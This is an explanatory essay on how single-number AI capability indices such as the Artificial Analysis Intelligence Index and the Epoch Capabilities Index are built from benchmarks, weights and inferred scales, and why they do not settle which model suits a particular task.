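# Single-score AI capability indices and why they do not settle which model suits a task

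## What a capability index is and what people use it for

A capability index is a single number that summarises how an AI model performs on many tests. Research groups and companies publish these indices to rank large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Two prominent examples are the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, a research group. Readers use the indices to follow the pace of progress, to judge which laboratory is ahead and to decide which model to buy. The last use is the most problematic, because someone else chose the tests and they may not match the work the buyer has in mind.

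### Benchmarks, scores, configurations and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers run on many models to compare the results. The practice is older than modern AI. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to reports from 1962 that measured computers on prototype tasks, so that customers didn't have to weigh each vendor's features one by one. By 1976 the US government was running mock programs for jobs such as file management and word processing before it bought a system. These early benchmarks were meant only to stand in for work that the buyer already knew about.

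A benchmark score depends on the scoring rule, and rules differ considerably. The simplest is the share of tasks that a model gets right at the first attempt. FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, is stricter, and an attempt that fails any one of its blocking checks earns zero, however good the rest of the code is. GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, credits a task only if the answer meets every criterion, while AutomationBench-AA, a test of office software workflows, gives partial credit. In the results that Artificial Analysis (2026) published in October 2026, the top score was 33% on GDP.pdf and 78% on AutomationBench-AA. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring rules, these results don't show that models are less than half as good at documents as at workflows.

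A model can also have more than one score on the same benchmark. Many models have a setting for how much effort they spend on reasoning before they answer, and Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, calls a model at one such setting a configuration. Scores can differ greatly between settings. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, but cost about ten times as much per task at maximum effort.

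The harness, meaning the software, tools and prompts a tester uses to run the model, also affects results. It matters most for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. For AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office projects, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that the agent gets a tool for running code, up to 500 turns and no internet access. A firm that lets the same model search the web and ask a colleague questions during the task may well get different results.

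### Why dozens of benchmarks turn into one number

Once the best models all score near the top of a benchmark, it no longer separates them. This is called saturation. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from its index for this reason. A month later it adopted a physics benchmark of 70 research-level questions but kept only 40 of them, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 in all five attempts. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues which found nearly half of sixty benchmarks saturated. Saturation makes it hard to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 on a single benchmark, because a test that was hard enough for the older model is trivial for the newer one, and the older model would have scored near zero on a test that challenges the newer one. The comparison requires joining several benchmarks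 together.

The table of results also has many gaps. Zhu took a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard in July 2026, which should be close to the best case, since one organisation runs all the tests under common conditions. Only 96 of the 548 configurations listed had scores on all twelve of the benchmarks Zhu studied. The missing results were mostly on the newer tests of paid professional work, which a business would probably most like to see. Index makers need a policy for such gaps. Epoch AI, for instance, scores a model only if it has results from at least four benchmarks.

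A full table for Zhu's snapshot would have more than 6,500 cells. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* describes the company's rankings as "closely watched by developers and enterprise buyers", and Zhu adds regulators to the audience. Few of these people have time to read twelve columns, but they can at least act on one number.

Indices combine benchmark results into a single number in broadly three ways. Some, like the Intelligence Index, average the scores using stated weights. Others, like Epoch AI's, use a latent scale, which treats ability as a hidden quantity and infers it from whatever scores exist using a statistical model. Indices based on ranks, wins or votes ignore the size of the scores and count how often one model comes out ahead of another.

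### Progress, leadership and choice

People put the resulting number to three uses, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

One use of a capability index is to track progress over time. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* offers a single scale "for comparing models over time". Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* used the index to show that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Epoch AI has also combined the scores with data on computing power, and estimates that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used model scores to calculate how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were behind the proprietary frontier. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi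 K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Tracking progress requires a scale that stays consistent for years, but it can tolerate some error in individual models' scores as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

Another use is to identify the strongest model overall at present. This requires nearly the opposite priorities from tracking progress over time. The tests must be hard enough to separate the current leaders, so the index maker keeps replacing them, and each replacement makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Artificial Analysis now has a separate index for each use. When it overhauled its Intelligence Index in October 2026, it launched a Progress Index on the same day to follow capability on one continuous scale. In its *AI Trends*, charts that run over time now use the Progress Index, and charts of each laboratory's or country's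 leading models use the Intelligence Index. The website Globaia has a chart of the AI race that goes back to 2023, which it based on the Intelligence Index until November 2026. It then switched to Epoch AI's scale because the new version of the Intelligence Index had re-scored only the newest models and could no longer show the earlier years.

The remaining use is to choose a model for a task. On its home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, Artificial Analysis invites visitors to "choose the best model and provider for your use case" and puts the Intelligence Index among the headline charts. The company also offers a tool that recommends models according to the user's priorities and another for building a custom benchmark, but most people will see the ranking first.

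What a buyer wants to know is task fit: how well a model does the buyer's own work, under the buyer's own conditions. The October 2026 results show how this can part company with overall strength. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, and it led on three of the nine component benchmarks. Five other models shared the lead on the remaining six. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished 12 points behind in the total and still had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line. A team that does mostly that kind of work could reasonably want to try Kimi first. (Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so a narrow lead on it could be luck.)

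The same results also give a decent reason to choose by overall score. On the benchmark of scientific research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59% against the leader's 63%, so someone who had picked it for its overall score would have given up little. The gap was wider on the hard physics questions, 61% against 72%, which might matter to a physicist. The useful question is therefore when a number designed to track progress, or to identify the strongest model overall, also helps someone choose a model for particular work, rather than whether single scores are good or bad in general.

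### Two views of a general score

Artificial Analysis calls its index a "more useful synthesis comparison between language models than any other metric in existence today", but says in the same passage that the index "may not apply directly to every use case". Epoch AI likewise says that a highly specialised model may get a low score on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

Raji and colleagues argue that "the imagined artifact of the 'general' benchmark does not actually exist". They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, the Muppet. The museum claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but it has only a series of arbitrary rooms, one of them devoted to carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Any dataset is similarly finite, and somebody chose what went into it, usually for convenience. Their main examples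 are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tasks. GLUE's makers picked from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and whether models still had room to improve. A high score on GLUE shows that a model can do those tasks, but nothing in the way the makers chose them connects the score to language understanding as a whole.

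I don't think Raji and colleagues would exempt an index from their criticism because it draws on many benchmarks. The benchmarks they criticize include GLUE, which was already a collection of tasks, and they write that the remedy for the museum's problem is "not to add more rooms". They also quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff on averages. She observed that 80% accuracy may be fine for classifying irises, but a person who means to eat a mushroom needs 99% or better from whatever classified it as edible. An average over the two tasks gives a percentage point the same weight in both.

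This argument rules out any claim that an index covers everything. Whether an index can predict performance on tasks outside it is a separate, empirical question. Even a haphazard set of tests could predict well if models that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and to a considerable extent they do. Raji and colleagues don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they want developers to aim them at concrete, well-scoped tasks, roughly as computer buyers did in the 1960s. The claim that an index is "more useful than any other metric" is comparative, so it could be true even if no metric captures general ability. The two views conflict mainly when a buyer assumes that the best available summary settles which model suits a particular job.

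*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) takes the objection further. It calls benchmarks "unsuitable measures of general intelligence", arguing that they contain only questions with known answers and so cannot test the ability to produce new insights. It adds that a system can reach a correct answer in many ways, including by guessing, so general intelligence is only one possible explanation. The point about known answers is now somewhat weaker, because FrontierCode 2.0 grades a code change on whether the software's maintainers would accept it, and many different changes could pass. The point about explanations still holds in theory, but a buyer may not care how a model reaches correct answers as long as it keeps doing so on the buyer's own tasks.

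### Construct validity

Both objections draw on construct validity, a concept from psychological testing that means the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. For example, GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe that reasoning directly, so a model's score is based on how many of its final answers exactly match the correct ones. If a model can score well by remembering similar problems, the count is accurate but the conclusion about reasoning is wrong. Predictive validity, the part of construct validity that matters most to a buyer, is how well a score predicts performance on something outside the test.

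*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers check that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. The review searched the proceedings of six leading conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read the 445 articles that introduced a suitable language-model benchmark. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even that figure is generous because it includes articles that merely suggested their design better captured what users intend. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The reviewers' judgments were somewhat noisy, with only moderate agreement on a sample of 46 papers that two people read. The review also predates most of the tests in the current indices, so its percentages may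 not apply to them.

An index inherits these weaknesses from its component benchmarks. Averaging can cancel out random error, but if several benchmarks reward the same irrelevant skill, the average does too. Claude Opus 5.5 led the October 2026 index by 58 points to 57, but without statistical tests or an estimate of the error, readers cannot tell whether a one-point lead is meaningful.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is meant to measure, such as reasoning or knowledge, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If these labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. For the capability benchmarks, agreement across labels was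 often about as strong as agreement within them. One benchmark of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks.

If tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge rank models in much the same order, as this result suggests, then merging them loses less information than their names imply. But for the same reason, a buyer who checks the "reasoning" score as well as the total may not be getting separate information about reasoning. Desai and colleagues also excluded every benchmark that requires more than one exchange with the model, to reduce computation. Their finding therefore doesn't cover the long, many-step tasks that make up much of the Intelligence Index, where models could differ in ways that short questions don't reveal.

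## Weighted averages: how the choice of tests and weights sets the ranking

The simplest way to merge several benchmark scores is to average them, with more weight on some than on others. Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way and publishes the weights, so outsiders can see how much each benchmark contributes to a model's total and how the total would change under different weights.

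### How the Intelligence Index adds up

Version 5.0.1, current since November 2026, covers nine benchmarks in four categories. Artificial Analysis gives each category 25% of the weight and divides that among the category's benchmarks. The index is the weighted sum I = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + …, where x_j is a model's score on benchmark j, w_j is that benchmark's weight, and the weights sum to 1.

| Category | Component | Weight | Items | Index points per extra item solved |
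|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | 91 | (uses an Elo rating) |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 657 | 0.008 |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | 100 | 0.05 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 | 0.11 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 | 0.15 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 | 0.21 |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 40 | 0.25 |
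| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 10% | 3,000 | 0.003 |
| General | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 5% | 3,000 | (depends on errors avoided) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the gain when a model fully solves one more item on every attempt. One more physics problem on CritPt adds as much as 25 more questions on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, or 75 more correct answers on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge. CritPt has 40 items and HLE-Diamond has 1,000, but each test gets 10% of the weight. Equal weights may be reasonable, since the physics problems take far more work, but three problems that happen to suit one model can add three-quarters of a point to its total.

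AA-Briefcase's result is an Elo rating rather than a percentage, so Artificial Analysis converts it before adding it to the index. A model's Elo rating rises as its work beats other models' work in direct comparisons. The conversion formula is (Elo − 500) / 2000, with the result limited to between 0 and 1, so a rating of 500 or lower becomes 0 and a rating of 2,500 or higher becomes 1. Between those ratings, a gain of 100 Elo points raises the converted score by 0.05, which adds 0.75 points to the 100-point index because the benchmark has a 15% weight. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest rating in October, 1,812, which gave it 9.8 of the 15 index points available from this benchmark.

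The test itself doesn't require dividing by 2,000. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, each Elo point would count double until a model reached the ceiling, as if the weight had gone from 15% to 30%. Statisticians call this rescaling normalisation, and they have long used it in indices that rank countries. The standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warns that some ways of rescaling increase the influence of an indicator whose values lie close together.

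Outsiders can't always reproduce an index's total score exactly. Artificial Analysis freezes a model's Elo rating for the index when it adds the model, but the rating on the website can change afterwards, as Raschka (2026) points out.

### Weights as exchange rates

Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 50 in law, while model B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, A leads by 70 to 67.5. If w is the weight on coding, A's total is 50 + 40w and B's is 75 − 15w. The totals are equal when w is 25/55, or about 45.5%, and B leads when w is lower. Changing the weights can therefore reverse the ranking without any change in the models, and a law firm would prefer B whatever the weights.

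The OECD handbook points out that a weight in an average is a trade-off, meaning the number of points on one test that make up for a lost point on another, though people usually think of it as the test's importance. This trade-off depends on the scoring rule as well as on the stated weight. If the index maker used a stricter grader that halved both models' law scores, law would matter less even though the weights hadn't changed. A's lead under equal weights would grow from 2.5 points to 8.75, and the weight on coding would have to fall below about 29% before B came out ahead.

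AA-Omniscience contributes two numbers to the index: the share of questions a model answers correctly, and one minus its hallucination rate. The hallucination rate rises when a model answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. In January 2026 the two numbers each had a weight of 6.25%. Since June, accuracy has counted twice as much as the other number. VentureBeat reported in January that one of Google's models had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, against 43% and 58% for Claude Opus 4.5. Under the January weights, Claude would gain about 1.2 more index points than Google's model from the two numbers, but under the June weights only about 0.3 more. A hospital that fears confident mistakes more than missing answers would probably prefer the January weights, or weights that penalize wrong answers even more.

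### Stated weight and effective weight

The stated weight of a component can be very different from its influence on the ranking. If every model scores 80 on a test, the test adds the same amount to every total, and the order would be the same without it. Its effective weight is zero. For component j the formula is:

effective weight = w_j × cov(x_j, I) / var(I)

Here var(I) is the variance of the index across models, a measure of how spread out the totals are. The covariance cov(x_j, I) is large when scores on component j vary a lot and rise and fall with the totals. Because the index is the weighted sum of its components, the effective weights add up to 1, and each is that component's share of the variance in the totals.

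Suppose an index gives two uncorrelated tests a stated weight of 50% each, but scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on the first test and 2 points on the second. The first test then has an effective weight of 99%, meaning that it accounts for 99% of the variance in the combined score. The ranking depends almost entirely on that test, even if the index maker wanted the two to count equally.

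HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, two leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 78% on reasoning, but Claude led 58% to 50% on knowledge. The reasoning half therefore has no effect on which of the two ranks higher.

Removing easy questions from a test gives it more influence on the ranking. Artificial Analysis did this when it cut CritPt v2 from 70 physics problems to 40. If two models both solve all 30 of the easy problems, an 11-point gap on the remaining 40 would be a gap of about 6 points on the full 70. The cut therefore makes CritPt contribute 1.75 times as much to the difference between those models' index scores, although its stated weight is still 10%.

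Three components account for about 70% of Kimi K3.1 Pro's 12-point deficit to Claude Opus 5.5, though they have 35% of the stated weight. Multiplying the gap on each component by its weight gives 3.75 points from Terminal-Bench-Science, 3.1 from HLE-Diamond and 1.6 from CritPt. The 12-point deficit therefore matters much less to a company that needs neither scientific research nor obscure academic knowledge.

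A test's effective weight depends on which models are being compared. A test that doesn't separate the leading models may still separate weak models from strong ones. When two tests rank models similarly, the formula attributes part of their shared variation to each, even though dropping either one might change very little.

### A year of revisions

Artificial Analysis changed its index repeatedly in 2026, which provides a rough natural experiment on how much the choice of tests matters.

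| Version | Date | Main changes | Leader and score, where published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | Three older tests out; office work, factual knowledge and research physics in | GPT-5.2 |
| 4.1 | June 16 | More weight on agents; IFBench out | Claude Fable 5, 60 |
| 4.1.1 | August 6 | New grader models; one test corrected | Claude Opus 5, 63 |
| 4.2 | September 4 | AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf in; GPQA Diamond out | Claude Fable 5.1 |
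| 4.3 | September 7 | Harder Terminal-Bench; AutomationBench-AA replaces a banking test | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, 53 each |
| 5.0 | October 27 | FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science in; GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR out | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The two main reasons for the changes were saturation and gaming. Because of saturation, the January version dropped MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench, and the top score fell from 73 to about 50. In June Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, for the same reason. Developers can game the index by training on public questions, so the company moved weight to benchmarks with private questions or answers. These benchmarks made up 20% of the index in June, 40% and then 45% in September, and 60% in October. As a result, outsiders can't inspect most of the material behind the ranking.

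Totals from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 63 in August to 51 on September 7, mostly because the tests had become harder. For this reason, Raschka, who lists the index in an online gallery of model designs, keeps separate entries for versions 4.3.2 and 5.0.

The revisions also changed the ranking, which a uniform drop in scores would not have done. On Friday, September 4, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Over the weekend, the company replaced components that made up 15% of the index's weight but kept the category weights the same. On Monday the two models tied at 53. In the new results, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against Claude's 52.0%, a lead worth 0.7 index points, and it also did better on AutomationBench-AA. Claude remained ahead on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific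 programming. Seven weeks later, SciCode was no longer in the index.

This comparison isolates the effect of the revision about as well as any could, because little else changes in three days, although the company also improved how it passes images to models in GDP.pdf. The larger revision in October is harder to interpret because many components changed at once. It widened the gap between the best model overall and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. A reader who tracked that gap without noticing the new version could easily have concluded that open-weight developers had suddenly fallen far behind in the autumn.

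Changing the tests changes what the index measures, while better grading is supposed to make the same measurement more accurate. The August revision was almost entirely a change in grading. Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the language models that grade three of the benchmarks and adopted a corrected version of the banking test. Most models moved by less than a point, and the same models stayed at the top. Muse Spark 1.2 rose the most, by 2.7 points, which is much smaller than the effect of changing the tests but larger than the gap between first and second place in October.

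For version 4.0, the company estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1%, based on more than ten repeated runs of some models. This interval covers random variation between runs of the same tests, but not the uncertainty about which tests belong in the index, which was evidently larger in 2026.

### How easily rankings flip

In other indices, weights seem to matter less when models are far apart. *FinTrace* (2026), a benchmark of long financial tasks, averages nine measures of performance. Language models judge six of them, so AI judgments get 67% of the weight by default. Splitting the weight equally between the judged and automatic measures barely changed the ranking. The two orders had a Kendall's tau of 0.974, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through behavioural experiments, ranked its models in the same order under four weightings,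 including one that used only one of the three components. Excluding unusable sessions from the average mattered more, raising one model's score from 26.4 to 48.3.

When thousands of models are ranked, many more of them have nearly equal scores. *BenchScope* (2026) tried 10,000 random sets of weights on six benchmarks and 4,576 models, and the ranking was much less stable under extreme weights than under nearly equal ones. The model that led with equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the mathematics test. The choice of benchmarks mattered even more than the weights. The ranking from the best set of four benchmarks had a tau of 0.943 with the full ranking, compared with 0.764 for the worst set. When three benchmarks were chosen for their independence from each other, only five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten.

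*BenchScope* also found that two of the six benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, carried nearly the same information, so an equally weighted average counted that information twice. The OECD handbook discusses the same problem in country indices, but adds that a high correlation doesn't prove two indicators redundant. In one index, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88, but someone could still sensibly care about both.

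*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) measures how models treat the people who talk to them rather than how capable they are. It tested ten models on 809 behaviours from 26 benchmarks, in 48,540 simulated conversations. Its main results count every conversation equally, so a benchmark with more behaviours has more weight. One benchmark supplies 109 of the 349 harmful behaviours, and so 31% of the score for avoiding them. When the researchers gave every benchmark equal weight, its share fell to 4%.

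The order of the models on helpful behaviours stayed the same. On avoiding harm, GPT-5.6 Terra stayed first, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from second to fourth and Claude Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. Terra also led Luna on helpful behaviours, but by only 0.2 percentage points, and removing either of two benchmarks reversed their order. The confidence interval for this gap ran from −1.3 to 1.7, so the data did not clearly separate the two models. GLM-5.2 ranked ninth out of ten for helpful behaviour overall but had the highest score on the creative support benchmark.

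The OECD handbook shows a similar pattern among countries when it ranks 23 of them on technological achievement, applying five weighting methods to the same eight indicators. Finland comes first every time (once in a tie), but Norway ranges from 5th to 16th. A country or model can keep a high rank under most weightings only if it is strong on nearly every measure.

*Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (Seth and McGillivray, 2018) describes a more disciplined way to check this. People agree on the lowest and highest weight each component could reasonably have, then test whether a comparison holds throughout that range. In the earlier example, model A beats model B throughout if the agreed range for coding is 50% to 70%, but with a range of 30% to 60% the winner depends on the weight chosen. Artificial Analysis could publish such ranges alongside its totals, which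 would make close rankings look much less decisive.

### Compensation and its alternatives

An average lets a high score on one component compensate for a low score on another. Model A's average doesn't show that it scored 90 in coding but only 50 in law. In Raschka's snapshot from early November, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, which includes 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same total but be very different to use.

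One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. The two models in the example tie exactly at 67.1, because 90 × 50 and 60 × 75 both equal 4,500. The geometric mean penalizes uneven scores and gives more credit for improvements in weak areas. For A, one extra point in law would offset a loss of about 1.8 points in coding, compared with one point in a plain average with equal weights.

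The United Nations Development Programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. Under the arithmetic mean, a high income could offset poor health at a constant rate. The OECD handbook notes that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas. The same incentive would apply to AI developers who want to climb a ranking, whereas under an arithmetic mean they would do better to gain points wherever that is easiest.

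The geometric mean still allows some compensation. The strictest rule is to use the lowest score, which puts B ahead by 60 to 50. Another is to set a minimum for every component, and a pass mark of 55 would eliminate A. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) connects these rules through the generalised mean:

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest score as p falls towards minus infinity. The paper favours lower values of p for measuring general intelligence, on the grounds that a system with no long-term memory isn't general, however well it does elsewhere.

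The choice of method can change a ranking greatly. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) applies a range of methods to ten countries. One country with a high income and very poor environmental performance ranks first under a method that derives weights from correlations in the data, but between eighth and tenth under most others. A method with a veto rule excludes it altogether.

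Stricter rules have their own problems. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, and hard new AI tests often produce zeros. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, defends ordinary averaging partly because the field is at an early stage. In its tests, other weights and a geometric mean made an important difference for a few countries, mostly in the middle of the ranking.

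Whether a high score on one test should make up for a low score on another depends on the work. A company that can send its coding to one model and its contracts to another loses little if each model is weak at the other's task. But if a single agent has to read a contract, write code based on it and report the result truthfully, a failure at any step ruins the job, and an average of the three skills will overstate how well the model does.

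The Intelligence Index takes an ordinary average of its four categories, so a model that failed every coding task could recover part of the loss by answering physics questions. Some of the tests within the index are stricter. On AutomationBench-AA, a model loses all its partial credit for a task if it breaks a rule it should have respected. GPT-6 Astra's score of 68.5% in September would have been 41.6% if only tasks completed flawlessly had counted. FrontierCode 2.0's blocking checks also prevent a model from making up for a failure by doing well on other checks.

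### What the weights should stand for

In *Mashup Indices of Development* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion criticised indices that rank countries with little guidance from theory. He wrote that the producer of such an index is essentially free to set an unusual number of "moving parts". He wanted clearer warnings for users and doubted that these indices add much to a "dashboard" that shows the components separately.

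A critic of a United Nations poverty index wrote in Oxfam's *Guest Blog* that it adds apples and oranges without a relative price for them. Economists can add up a household's consumption because market prices provide weights, at least under certain conditions, but the dimensions of poverty have no such prices. Points on a physics test and points on a coding test have no market prices either, so the maker of an AI index has to get the weights from somewhere else.

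Artificial Analysis weights its four categories equally, but the result still depends on how it divides the tests into categories. If it split coding into two categories and kept all categories equal, coding would rise from 25% to 40% of the index. Science also makes up a quarter of the index, even for users who do no science. Without that category, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra would grow from about one point to roughly three, assuming GPT-6 Astra's physics score is about the same at maximum effort as at high effort. The company dropped equal weights in June, when agents got 34% and general abilities 18%, and returned to them in October.

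Another approach is to choose tests and weights by economic importance. OpenAI's GDPval takes tasks from 44 occupations in sectors that are important to US GDP. The Intelligence Index gave a version of it the largest weight, 20%, in June, cut that to 10% in September and dropped the test in October. Weights based on economic output have a clear meaning, but they reflect the work people do now, much of which may be work nobody buys a frontier model to do.

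In *GDPx*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or lists of occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where advanced models pay for themselves quickly. GDPx therefore covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and AI that improves itself, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance.

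This choice is sensible for an investor or someone tracking frontier models, provided the forecast is right. It is close to useless for an insurer, because leaving out a field gives that field a weight of zero. A field's actual influence on the ranking can also differ greatly from what was intended. Nearly every model scored exactly zero on the finance and legal tasks, so those two of the eleven fields hardly affect the ranking. A geometric mean across fields would give almost every model an overall score of zero.

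GDPx also has a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, because safety filters in some models sometimes block those tasks. Its makers consider the affected models' overall scores artificially low. That view makes sense for measuring underlying ability, but the lower score is the relevant one for a biology laboratory, which has to use the models with their filters.

None of these schemes bases its weights on a particular user's priorities. Decancq and Lugo, in *Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being*, propose that weights should be explicit, be judged by the trade-offs they create, and respect the preferences of the people concerned. A public index of AI models can easily make its weights explicit, but it can't fully respect its users' preferences, because a physicist and an accountant have different preferences and would get the same score.

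Index makers can reasonably reply that any synthesis needs weights, and that refusing to choose them usually means equal weights, which are also a choice. According to the OECD handbook, no objective method of choosing weights exists, but such indices are still legitimate if the process is transparent. Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, conversion formula, revision history and individual benchmark results. A law firm that dislikes these choices can set the weight for physics to zero and recalculate the total in a spreadsheet. It can also add Harvey LAB-AA, a benchmark of legal work that Artificial Analysis runs but gives no weight in the index.

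## Putting models and tests on one inferred scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses an inferred scale that, unlike a weighted average, can compare models tested on different benchmarks, even years apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) described the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with funding from Google DeepMind. Epoch AI now applies it to a regularly updated set of results, which currently covers 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

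### From exam questions to benchmarks

The idea comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that test designers developed for exams. If one student gets 85% on an easy paper and another gets 70% on a hard one, the marks alone don't show who is more able. Item response theory gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them all together from the pattern of right and wrong answers. A question is probably hard if strong students miss it, and students who answer it correctly are probably strong. Although these estimates depend on each other, the answers determine both sets of values if enough students have answered some of the same questions.

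ECI does the same with AI models in place of students and whole benchmarks in place of questions. MMLU, a knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, contributes one average score per model. Ho and colleagues used averages because results for individual questions are unavailable for many benchmarks, and they wanted to cover as wide a range of tasks and difficulties as possible.

Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is a logistic function, which traces an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%:

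expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly the expected score changes with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a test of machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, it needs about 35. ARC-AGI is therefore better than WeirdML at separating models close to its difficulty, but it works over a narrower range of capability.

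On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, ten points of capability equal one logit, the natural unit of the logistic curve. A model at 164 is 1.4 logits above the benchmark's difficulty, so its expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. A model at 166 has an expected score of about 83%. If the benchmark's difficulty were 165, the two models' expected scores would be about 48% and 52%. At a difficulty of 120, both would be about 99%, and the benchmark would be useless for comparing the models.

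The curve can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score. In a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4. The logistic curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the capability estimate.

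### Fitting the scale

The scale depends on overlapping results. Suppose an old model scores 50% on test 1 and 12% on test 2, and both tests have a slope of 0.1. Test 2 must then be about 20 points harder than test 1. A newer model has no score on test 1 but scores 73% on test 2. That puts it 10 points above test 2's difficulty, and so 30 points above the old model.

In the data behind Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K's grade-school problems, and GPT-5 at high effort scored 27% on FrontierMath's easier tiers. If those were the only results, an average would put GPT-4 far ahead. But both models also took OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems, where GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91%. The version of ECI based on this data put GPT-4 at 126 and GPT-5 at 150. The Intelligence Index drops old, saturated benchmarks, but Epoch AI's staff confirmed in the discussion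 of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that ECI keeps many of them because they still help place older models on the scale.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. From these scores they estimated 253 numbers, mostly capabilities, difficulties and slopes. They started with the same capability for every model and the same difficulty and slope for every benchmark, then adjusted these values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. They ignored missing scores, which is harmless if the scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how well the model would have done, but not if developers leave out bad results.

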